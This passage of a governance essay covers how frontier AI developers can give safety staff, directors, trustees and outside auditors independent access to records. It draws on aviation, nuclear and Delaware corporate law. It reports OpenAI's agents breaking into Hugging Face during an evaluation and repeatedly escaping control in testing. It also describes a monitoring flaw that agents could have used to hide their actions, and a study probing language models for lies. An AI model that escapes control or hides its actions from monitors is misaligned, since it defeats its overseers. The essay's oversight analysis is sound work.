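Schuett (2023) makes the case for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He uses the "three lines" model, which auditors use to describe who is responsible for what in managing risk. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, here the engineers and their managers. The second is the specialists who advise and monitor them, which is where most safety teams belong. The third is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. Schuett expects internal audit to find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk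 and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that it adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it is limited by its auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. Reporting to the board makes capture harder but doesn't rule it out, because an auditor who hopes to move into management soon has a reason to go easy on managers.

The dual line is the best arrangement for the safety function itself, as long as the committee controls the head of safety's pay and dismissal. When the executive and the committee disagree, she will tend to follow whichever of them has that control. The dual line does not replace internal audit, because a team that designs safeguards should not certify them. Gomez and colleagues similarly note that auditors recruited from safety teams may end up auditing controls they recently helped to design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off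 period. A developer that can afford only one of the two should start with the dual line, because it supports daily use of the access right, and hire outside auditors.

### Setting up internal audit

In a desk study of internal audit, Gomez and colleagues asked which risks to audit, who should do the work, how often, and with what information. They listed and compared the options for each question, using professional auditing standards and the literature on AI governance. Their ratings are reasoned judgements based largely on other industries, not measurements of audits at AI developers.

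Audits can examine a model's behaviour, the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls, or governance, such as who can override a safety decision. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and their results go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their results stay current for longer, but they can miss technical failures.

They favour "co-sourcing", in which an internal head of audit owns the plan, reports to the board, and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The company can then reserve its most sensitive material for its own auditors while still involving outsiders. However, co-sourcing requires more coordination, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a finding. Outsourcing everything is quicker to set up, but a firm that also sells the developer consultancy or software has a conflict of interest.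 A developer can change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

High-risk areas are normally audited once a year. Gomez and colleagues accept this as a baseline but doubt it is enough for a frontier developer, where a new model or a wave of hiring can make findings obsolete within months. They note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. They would keep annual audits for governance and stable systems, audit the riskiest areas every three or six months after serious incidents, and use automated checks where continuous monitoring is practical. They also recommend unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. Because major releases are only months apart, such a review must start soon after one release to inform the next.

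Their findings on information are the most relevant to the access right. Organisation charts and policies show only what the company intends. Auditors also need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff follow the procedures, and technical material to judge a model. If the developer will not share the technical material even under tight security, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. The directors will then know that material was withheld, even if they do not know its contents.

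### What the developers and the EU Code provide

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the main safety role to a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders. The group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The group advises the executive whose plans its advice may disrupt. The framework covers decisions about models and leaves the group's pay and budget to the company's ordinary management.

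Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive jointly made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate. The officer also oversaw the resources for carrying out the policy and had to notify the board promptly of breaches that posed a material risk of catastrophe. These powers and duties made the post stronger than an advisory role. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so an assessment of the current post needs to establish which of them remain and who can replace the officer. A duty to report to the board does not by itself prevent the chief executive from removing the officer.

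The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the AI Act, gives more detail on organisational structure. Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk. As Gomez and colleagues summarise it, a signatory must define, assign and document responsibility for assessing its risk management, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets the company choose internal or external assessors.

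The Code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate. The executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development, so the first arrangement in the table is excluded. The board or its equivalent must ensure that the people responsible have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This covers much of what the head of safety needs, but it does not give the board sole power to dismiss her.

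### The Boeing test

There have been attempts in aviation to protect examiners who stay on the payroll of the company they examine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work of certifying aircraft on the FAA's behalf. They do this under an "organization designation authorization" (ODA), and the employees who do the work form the ODA unit. Boeing's ODA unit has more than a thousand members.

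In November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. According to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, who led the committee's investigation, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The percentages don't show how many people changed a finding as a result. But people who fear the consequences of reporting pressure are unlikely to insist on seeing records that a manager doesn't want to hand over.

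The investigation also looked at MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself and did so repeatedly before both crashes. The House Transportation Committee reports that, during development, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing asked about repeated activation, and the company's engineers and test pilots judged it no worse than a single activation. According to Business Jet Traveler, representatives in some cases raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and the company failed to change the design adequately. They may have kept the concerns from the FAA out of fear, or because they thought the matter was settled.

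Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for Boeing's 737 MAX, approved the flight-control software MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing gave him a stock bonus after the aircraft's first flight, partly for helping to keep the programme on schedule. He told the House Transportation Committee that no engineers reported directly to him, because each reported to the head of a speciality. The committee thought this structure had weakened both oversight and accountability. Separate reporting lines remove one source of pressure on staff, but someone still has to make sure that what staff know reaches the person who decides.

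Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), the part of the Act that is now section 44742 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large passenger or cargo aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. A supervisor who does so personally faces a civil penalty. Interference means "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the member improperly. It also includes giving a member other duties that conflict with the certification work. A similar rule would be useful at an AI developer whose safety staff also have product deadlines.

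That definition of interference would cover a manager who shouts, but probably not one who awards a slightly smaller pay rise. Members must report interference to an office of the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA, so the FAA may hear the company's account first.

Under section 44736 of the U.S. Code, *Organization designation authorizations*, neither the company nor the FAA may prohibit a unit member from communicating with FAA staff or seeking their advice. For makers of large aircraft and their engines, the FAA must also assign advisers who talk to members on an ongoing basis. Members can therefore be in touch with the regulator without having a grievance, just as a head of safety with scheduled meetings can see the directors without one.

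Since January 2022, Congress has also required the FAA to approve each new member a company selects, under section 44741 of the U.S. Code. The FAA must answer an application within 30 days, can withdraw its approval at any time and may not delegate the decision to the company. The approval requirement keeps unqualified people out, but the section does not require the FAA's consent before the company dismisses a member. A developer that adopts this approval rule should also require outside consent for removal.

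Congress had also ordered a review by an expert panel, which examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews. The panel's February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by restructuring the unit's management, but that some opportunities remained, particularly through salaries and the company's ranking of whom to furlough first. Managers who decided on pay and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from their own reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report. The panel recommended a more autonomous investigation process.

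The panel also examined how Boeing paid its executives. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus award. A developer that protects its safety staff's pay but rewards everyone else for speed will still give its managers a strong reason to resist questions.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). This shows that the FAA found the criticisms sound, but not whether Boeing has since fixed the problem. The evidence up to 2024 suggests that banning interference and giving safety staff direct access to the regulator both help, but that neither is enough while the company's managers control those staff's pay.

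### The nuclear rule

Nuclear regulation requires a result instead of banning particular acts. Criterion I of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50*, which dates from 1970, covers quality assurance staff, who check that safety-related work at a plant meets its requirements. These staff must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the company has carried them out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The company may choose any structure that gives staff this independence and authority, but the people in charge of quality assurance must have direct access to the managers they need. Criterion XVIII adds that auditors may not have direct responsibilities in the area they audit.

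Appendix B's standard of "sufficient" independence is harder to evade than a list of forbidden acts. Giving an employee a small pay rise as punishment for asking a question would count against the company. The drawback is that people can disagree over how much independence is "sufficient". The NRC can settle such disagreements at a nuclear plant, but AI developers have no equivalent regulator for their safety staff. A developer should therefore adopt the nuclear wording as the purpose of its rule and then specify who controls safety staff's pay, removal and budget. It should also guarantee them access to the board, which Appendix B does not mention, as well as the access to management that Appendix B requires.

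### Whether independence costs the engineers' trust

Engineers may talk less freely to someone who reports to the directors. An engineer who would tell a colleague at the next desk about a strange result might wait to be sure before telling an examiner. If that happens often, an independent safety team could know less than before, despite its stronger rights of access.

Evidence from Boeing partly supports this worry. The FAA panel found that employees preferred to take safety issues to their own managers and doubted that the company's reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous. Some engineers in the ODA unit who worked outside Washington state felt isolated. In some parts of the company, people could not exchange information openly with unit members during the design phase, and the panel thought this might be hampering the engineering.

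But it is unclear whether independence was the cause. Employees were also confused about which reporting system to use, and did not always hear what came of their reports. The isolated engineers worked far from the main group, with little organised mentoring, at a time when experienced colleagues were leaving. The panel judged that these problems did not interfere with the members' delegated functions. Employees' preference for telling their manager also makes it easier for a manager to filter information, so it is a reason to build trust in the alternative rather than abandon it.

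A developer can keep safety staff close to the engineers without putting them under the same boss. Safety staff can sit with the research team, attend its planning meetings and help with its problems, while the committee controls the head of safety's pay and the head of safety controls theirs. Appendix B similarly lets someone from the designer's organisation check a design, provided that person did not do the original design. Safety staff can also tell engineers how they used their answers, which Boeing often failed to do.

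Some loss of candour will probably remain. An access right partly makes up for this, because the researcher can open the logs and ask direct questions, but she often learns from a casual remark which logs to open. It therefore makes sense to leave some safety researchers inside the research department to build safeguards, and to give the formal examinations to colleagues outside it. The researchers who stay will still depend on the head of research for their pay, so the head of safety should have a say in their reviews.

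## Getting information to the board without passing through executives

If executives don't control the head of safety's pay or job, she can tell the directors what she knows. But she may not know enough, so directors also need their own way to get records and answers. At OpenAI and Anthropic, directors can already inspect company records even if executives object, because both are Delaware companies and Delaware law gives directors that right.

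### What a director may demand

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose "reasonably related to the director's position as a director". If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, for permission to inspect and copy the records in a fast-track proceeding. The company then has to prove that the director's purpose is improper.

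A director who wants safety records can usually pass this test easily. If she must vote on a release, or oversee the people who decide on it, she has an obvious reason to read the logs of a training run in which the model behaved strangely. She would fail the test if she wanted the logs to help a rival company. The case is harder if she has fallen out with the chief executive and hopes the logs will embarrass him, because her job includes checking on management but not pursuing a feud. The court need not refuse her outright, since it can attach conditions to the inspection, such as limits on who sees the copies.

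Companies may also respond to an awkward request by claiming legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential. In the leading case, *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), directors of Morgans Hotel Group had shut a fellow director, Jason Kalisman, out of discussions about a major transaction and withheld the lawyers' advice from him. The Court of Chancery held that a director is normally a joint client for legal advice the company receives while he is on the board, so the company cannot assert privilege against him.

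The court recognised three exceptions. The parties can agree on a limit in advance, or the board can openly form a special committee with its own lawyers. The company can also withhold legal advice once it and the director are so clearly opponents that she can't reasonably expect its lawyers to be acting for her. A director who quarrels with management over safety should therefore ask for the records before she threatens to sue. But even an open quarrel affects only her access to legal advice, not to ordinary records such as training logs.

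In 2020, in litigation over the office-rental company WeWork, the same court held that managers cannot on their own withhold the company's privileged material from its directors. The legal department's advice against sharing a document is therefore not a sufficient reason for a vice-president to withhold it from a director.

Section 220(d) gives directors access to records but not to conversations with employees. A director who wants to question an engineer needs either the engineer's willingness to talk or the backing of the full board, which can instruct employees to answer. The court is also slow relative to AI development, since even a fast-track case usually takes weeks. And the director would have to sue the company she helps to run, which few directors would do lightly.

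### Stockholders and observers

A stockholder's right is much narrower. She must have a proper purpose, describe that purpose and the records she wants in reasonable detail, and show that the records specifically relate to the purpose. In March 2025 Delaware also limited which documents count as records for a stockholder. The list includes the charter and bylaws, minutes, papers given to the board, recent annual financial statements and the questionnaires in which directors declare their outside interests.

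Most of these documents were written for the directors or the stockholders, so a stockholder who reads them learns mainly what executives told the board. The list does not include emails or training logs. A court can order the company to produce other records only if the stockholder makes a strong case that she needs those particular ones. Delaware's legislators wrote these limits for stockholders. To rule out any argument that they also restrict directors, a developer can state in its bylaws that a director's right to inspect records covers logs, incident tickets and agent transcripts.

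A board observer, who may attend meetings and receive papers but has no vote, has no inspection right under section 220, only the rights her contract gives her. Such contracts commonly let the company exclude her when the board discusses legal advice or a matter in which she has a conflict of interest. If the contract promises her the board's papers, she sees what the directors see but has no right to the underlying records. Her remedy is to sue for breach of contract, which she may be unable to do if the contract is between two companies and she is not a party to it.

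### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

In 2023, the board of a nonprofit oversaw all of OpenAI. Its directors had a statutory right to inspect records, but some of them later said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had kept them poorly informed. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as CEO, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

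Altman returned after five days. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a critical history of the company, 745 of its 770 employees had threatened to resign unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the affair and concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". When Toner's interview came out, the board's new chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter. He said the review had found that the old board's decision was not based on concern about product safety or security.

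The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Altman may have told the directors too little without doing anything that required his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check its findings on each of Toner's claims. Toner and Taylor also both have decisions to defend, Toner her own and Taylor the company's.

If Toner is right, section 220(d) would have helped only with questions the directors knew to ask. A director who hasn't heard of a planned launch cannot demand its records. If she is given a wrong description of a safety process, she has no reason to check it until something makes her doubt it. People who work near the engineers are more likely to notice that something is missing, so a director may want them to investigate.

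### Whether a director may send safety staff

Delaware's statute allows a stockholder to inspect records through an "attorney or other agent". Section 220(d), which covers directors, has no such wording, so a company could argue that directors must inspect records themselves. A director could reply that she cannot judge a model checkpoint without an expert to run it. The court would probably let her bring an expert who promised confidentiality, but it might not rule before the model is released.

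The board would be safer settling the matter before any dispute, by passing a resolution that named safety staff act for the board safety committee and that anyone who receives a request from them must treat it as the committee's own. The access list in the model clause does this. Because a resolution rests on the board's general authority over the company, it can also cover interviews, which section 220(d) does not. Executives cannot repeal the resolution, though a majority of the directors can.

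Directors benefit too, because Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from employees or from experts chosen with reasonable care. If something goes wrong, a director who had capable people check the logs is in a better position than one who read a summary and asked no questions.

A director whose colleagues will not pass such a resolution has only her own right under section 220(d). If she wants a safety researcher's help, she should send the company a written demand that names the researcher as her expert. If the company objects, its dispute is with her, and the researcher has broken no rule. The researcher should not quietly copy logs for her, because the company could treat this as mishandling restricted data.

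German law goes further, both on access to records and on who can inspect them. Large German companies have a management board that runs the company and a supervisory board that oversees it. Under section 111(2) of the Stock Corporation Act, the supervisory board may inspect the company's books and may assign the task to individual members or outside experts without a court's approval.

Germany strengthened section 107(4) of the same Act in 2021, after the collapse of the payments company Wirecard. Any member of the supervisory board's audit committee can now obtain information directly from the heads of the central departments responsible for accounting, internal controls, risk management, internal audit and the financial audit. The member asks through the committee's chair, who must pass the answer on to all the other members. The committee must tell the management board about the inquiry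 without delay, but does not need its consent.

A developer could copy this rule with a few changes. The German list of departments probably covers a head of safety whose department manages risk, but not the head of research, and it does not cover the engineer who ran the training run. The developer would need to add both. It should still require that every member receive the answer, which prevents one director from using information selectively. But a chair who is close to the chief executive could hold up a question, so a member should be able to ask it directly if the chair has not passed it on within a day. The committee could also tell management only after it has the answers.

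### What OpenAI's memorandum gives the nonprofit

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI made commitments in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed in return not to object. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarises the largely parallel commitments that Delaware obtained. Clauses 9 to 13 of the California memorandum determine much of what the nonprofit can learn about the PBC, where the engineers work.

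| Clause | What it provides | Who controls the information |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, oversees safety processes and has an approval right under a contract | Unclear, because the contract is unpublished |
| 10 | The committee's chair may attend PBC board and committee meetings and receives what the PBC's directors receive | Mainly management, which prepares the papers |
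| 11 | The committee may require safety measures, up to halting a release | Not addressed, though the committee can withhold its approval until it has what it needs |
| 12 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Not addressed |
| 13 | The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably requires | The nonprofit's board, if the two disagree |

Clause 9 gives the committee the task of "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. Reviewing a practice implies seeing some evidence of it, but the clause does not specify which records the committee may demand, from whom or by when. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, so outsiders cannot tell how far it extends without knowing what that practice was. The details may be in the contract or in the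 board's written consent of September 2024, which sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish both.

Under clause 10, the chair receives all information "regularly shared" with the PBC's board and any additional information shared with it about the safety and security of AI. This prevents executives from briefing the PBC's directors about an incident and leaving him out. But the clause entitles him only to what the board receives, so it doesn't help him if executives also keep the incident from the directors.

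The same clause bars the chair, currently Zico Kolter, from sitting on the PBC's board. This makes him more independent of the company, but it also denies him a director's statutory right to inspect its records, because section 220(d) gives that right only to members of the company's own board. Directors who sit on both boards have that right at the PBC, where Kolter is an observer.

He may have a way around this. Under *Kalisman*, a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director who serves as its representative. The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and could argue that they represent it, but a court might disagree. It would be simpler for the contract between the two bodies to give every member of the safety committee the same inspection rights as a PBC director.

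Clause 11 lets the committee halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. It doesn't give the committee a right to information, but executives who want to release a model have a good reason to answer the committee's questions. Clause 12 adds nothing on access.

Clause 13 comes closest to an access right. The nonprofit may ask for access to the PBC's research, models, tools and employees to support its mission, and the PBC must provide reasonable access free of charge. If they disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably requires, the nonprofit board's decision "shall control". Under the other clauses, executives can largely decide what the nonprofit sees.

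The clause still has gaps. It refers to "services and resources", which the PBC might argue means help with the nonprofit's charitable work rather than interviews about a security incident. That seems the weaker reading, since the nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and overseeing the PBC is one way it pursues that mission. The clause also doesn't mention logs or incident tickets, and it sets no deadline. Any access to research or intellectual property must preserve its value, which the PBC could cite to restrict the most sensitive material.

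The nonprofit's full board, not the safety committee, has the final say. Nine of its 11 members, including Altman, also sit on the PBC's board. If all 11 vote and a simple majority decides, the other two need the support of four of those nine to win a vote.

Another commitment may make those directors more willing to agree. On safety and security issues, PBC directors may consider only the mission, and Not For Private Gain's *november update* notes that these issues include all actions and decisions of the safety committee's members. If the committee asks for logs and the request reaches the PBC's board, the directors cannot refuse on the grounds that a delay would cost money. But this duty binds directors, and an executive can turn down a request before any director hears of it.

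The nonprofit could use clause 13 to ask the PBC to lend it a few safety researchers, who would work full time for the committee. The committee would then have staff who know where the logs are and can read them. The researchers would remain the PBC's employees, so the committee would need to control their pay and dismissal while they worked for it.

### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for information or data before its final review had also led to delays many other times. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

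This is the best public evidence that the committee's questions have an effect. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or why. The lack of pushback may mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to withhold.

The testimony also concerns releases. Executives want those to go ahead, so they have a reason to answer the committee quickly. They have less reason to hurry when it asks about a training run or an internal test that is already under way. Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident, which gives the committee a reason to ask for the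 records now, but only after the harm has been done.

In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain cited the apparent lack of oversight staff when it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with clause 13. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about who does safety research, so he may only have been describing the daily work. The PBC may also be lending staff to the committee without announcing it. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the agreement on support is not public, so its rating is a reason to ask OpenAI for details but does not establish that OpenAI broke its word.

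The review also criticised the overlap between the two boards. That overlap had grown in July 2026, when, according to the OpenAI Foundation, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards. Both men run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum required OpenAI to have, by late October 2026, a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had not named one at the time of the review.

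It did so on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, concedes that his appointment met the requirement but objects that nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards.

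Christiano probably adds more to the committee's ability to ask questions than to its voting power, because he has trained models and evaluated them for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. However, the memorandum guarantees information only to the committee's chair, and the announcement does not specify what information Christiano will receive as an observer.

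The PBC also promised to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain found no report in September 2026 and expected one soon, because the reorganisation was in late October 2025. No report had clearly appeared by mid-November 2026. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it is not late. A useful report would describe what the committee asked for, how long the answers took and whether anyone refused.

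In November 2026 California sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

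No court has tested these claims. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified. A company may also have reasons to resist an opponent in a legal dispute that do not apply to its own directors. Still, the committee can use the complaint to ask for the full list of incidents and the date on which it first heard of each one.

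### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also has a body outside management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that can change who sits on the board. The trust holds a special class of shares that have no economic value but let it elect a growing number of the seven directors, eventually a majority. Its members in 2026 include the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs and the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, relaying a Fortune report.

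Less is public about what the Trust can find out. In 2023, Anthropic said the special shares also entitled the Trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. The 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share certain decisions about a model's capabilities, and the report behind them, with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy and can rewrite it again. In both cases, the trustees receive what someone at Anthropic has prepared for them. Anthropic has not published a term that lets them question an engineer or read a log, although the Trust's unpublished documents may contain one.

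The directors whom the Trust elects have the full right of inspection under section 220(d). As a stockholder, the Trust has only a narrower right, unless a court accepts that those directors represent it and that it may see what they see. Anthropic could settle the question by giving the trustees a written right to any record that a director may inspect. The trustees need this information to judge whether the directors they elected are asking the right questions and whether to re-elect them.

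Anthropic has also published the kind of progress report that OpenAI promised. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses how far the company has advanced its charter's purpose and ends with a commentary from the Trust, where the trustees can publicly disagree with management. The commentary would be more useful to outsiders if each year the trustees also listed the records they had requested and which of them they had not received.

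## Giving outside auditors access to staff and records

Directors and trustees can act on what they learn about a developer, but customers, insurers and the public seldom hear it, so they have to rely on an outside auditor to investigate and report. A UK financial auditor has a legal right to demand books and explanations, whereas an AI auditor usually gets only the access the developer grants by contract. The terms of that contract are therefore the first thing to check when judging how far to trust an audit.

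### What an auditor must see to reach a conclusion

The access an auditor needs depends on what they intend to report about the strange training run. To report that the finished model behaves normally in a set of tests, the auditor needs the model and enough queries. To report that the company's monitoring would have caught the odd behaviour, the auditor also needs the monitoring system, its alert rules and the run's logs. To report that the company followed its own safety policy, the auditor needs the messages and minutes in which people decided to carry on, and interviews with those people. To report that the company hid nothing, the auditor needs to choose the records personally and compare them with others that the company didn't expect an outsider to open.

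Brundage and colleagues turn this idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they take still less for granted, and at AAL-4, they can rule out material deception by the company.

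The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If that is right, no auditor today can honestly certify that a developer concealed nothing important.

The paper proposes giving auditors more access at higher levels. This can include access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a developer could show some material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Such a summary has the same weakness as an executive's summary, unless the auditors control the system or can check samples against the originals.

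Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews. An auditor whose access ends when the report is finished can't do these reviews, so the contract needs to include a right to return.

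The levels are a proposal that no regulator has to apply. Staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, and those organisations have an interest in auditors getting deep access. The levels are still useful for checking whether an auditor claims too much.

### How much access, data and computing power

Developers resist giving auditors deep access to their models because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues examined whether an auditor with shallow access could compensate with more queries or computing power. They found that this depends on the task, and their method shows what an auditor and a developer could trade in a negotiation.

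The small neural network that plays the auditor, called a probe, receives some information S from the model under audit and returns an estimate, h(S), of the property the auditor wants to know. Three numbers describe its resources:

- ℓ is the depth of access. At ℓ = 0 the probe sees only the model's answer, at ℓ = 1 it also sees the raw scores behind the answer, and each further step adds one internal layer, starting from the output end.
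- n is the number of queries.
- p is the number of parameters in the probe, which stands for computing power.

For each combination, the researchers trained probes of several designs and recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). They looked for combinations with equal scores. If deep access with few queries scores the same as shallow access with many, the auditor can substitute one for the other without weakening the audit. If extra queries never raise the score, they can't make up for the missing access.

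In the bias task, the probe estimated how differently a model f treats two groups, marked a = 1 and a = 0:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|$$

The gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. An average becomes more accurate with more examples, which helps explain why the number of queries mattered more than depth of access here. Depth was decisive in the test with substituted answers, which used 1,500 classifiers.

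The lie detection tests used language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and gave the probes between 100 and 3,000 queries for each model. When the lies were of a kind missing from the probe's training data, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did. This is the most awkward result for anyone writing a contract, because a real auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect.

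A better probe might achieve more with the same resources, so P is only a lower bound on what an auditor could do. The researchers also knew the right answers, which auditors don't. None of the tasks involved incident tickets or interviews, although the researchers note that others could extend the method to documents and logs. The paper therefore doesn't justify offering auditors extra computing time in place of a conversation with an engineer. It does support writing all three quantities into the contract, because an auditor with full access to a model and a hundred queries may learn less than one with limited access and many more queries.

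### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, sent three people to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and published their findings in August 2026. The limits on their work included a set of seven agreed questions and a ban on querying the main model.

OpenAI initially planned for two days on site. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Under the original plan, they would have written the report from a less complete record and might not have learned how much was missing.

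The developer had opened the records, but three investigators could not read everything in six days and lacked the time and staff to use the records properly. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged considerably less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports.

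OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report and did. METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, and praised the access they eventually received. They also disclosed that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

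That admission is the best evidence for giving auditors a standing right of access. Even though OpenAI cooperated, the independent investigators still softened or weighed some choices with the next invitation in mind. An auditor who can return without an invitation has less reason to make choices that way.

The same two organisations also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

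This access let the researchers find vulnerabilities, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which the company could redact sensitive information. The researchers could not disclose the redactions on their own authority. They expected more openness in future evaluations.

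### What the developers promised and what they agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then Altman pledged access like an employee's, but the phrase had no fixed meaning. METR offered a usable definition in October, writing that outside experimenters should ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. By that standard, someone evaluating training runs could read the training code but would not be entitled to see payroll records.

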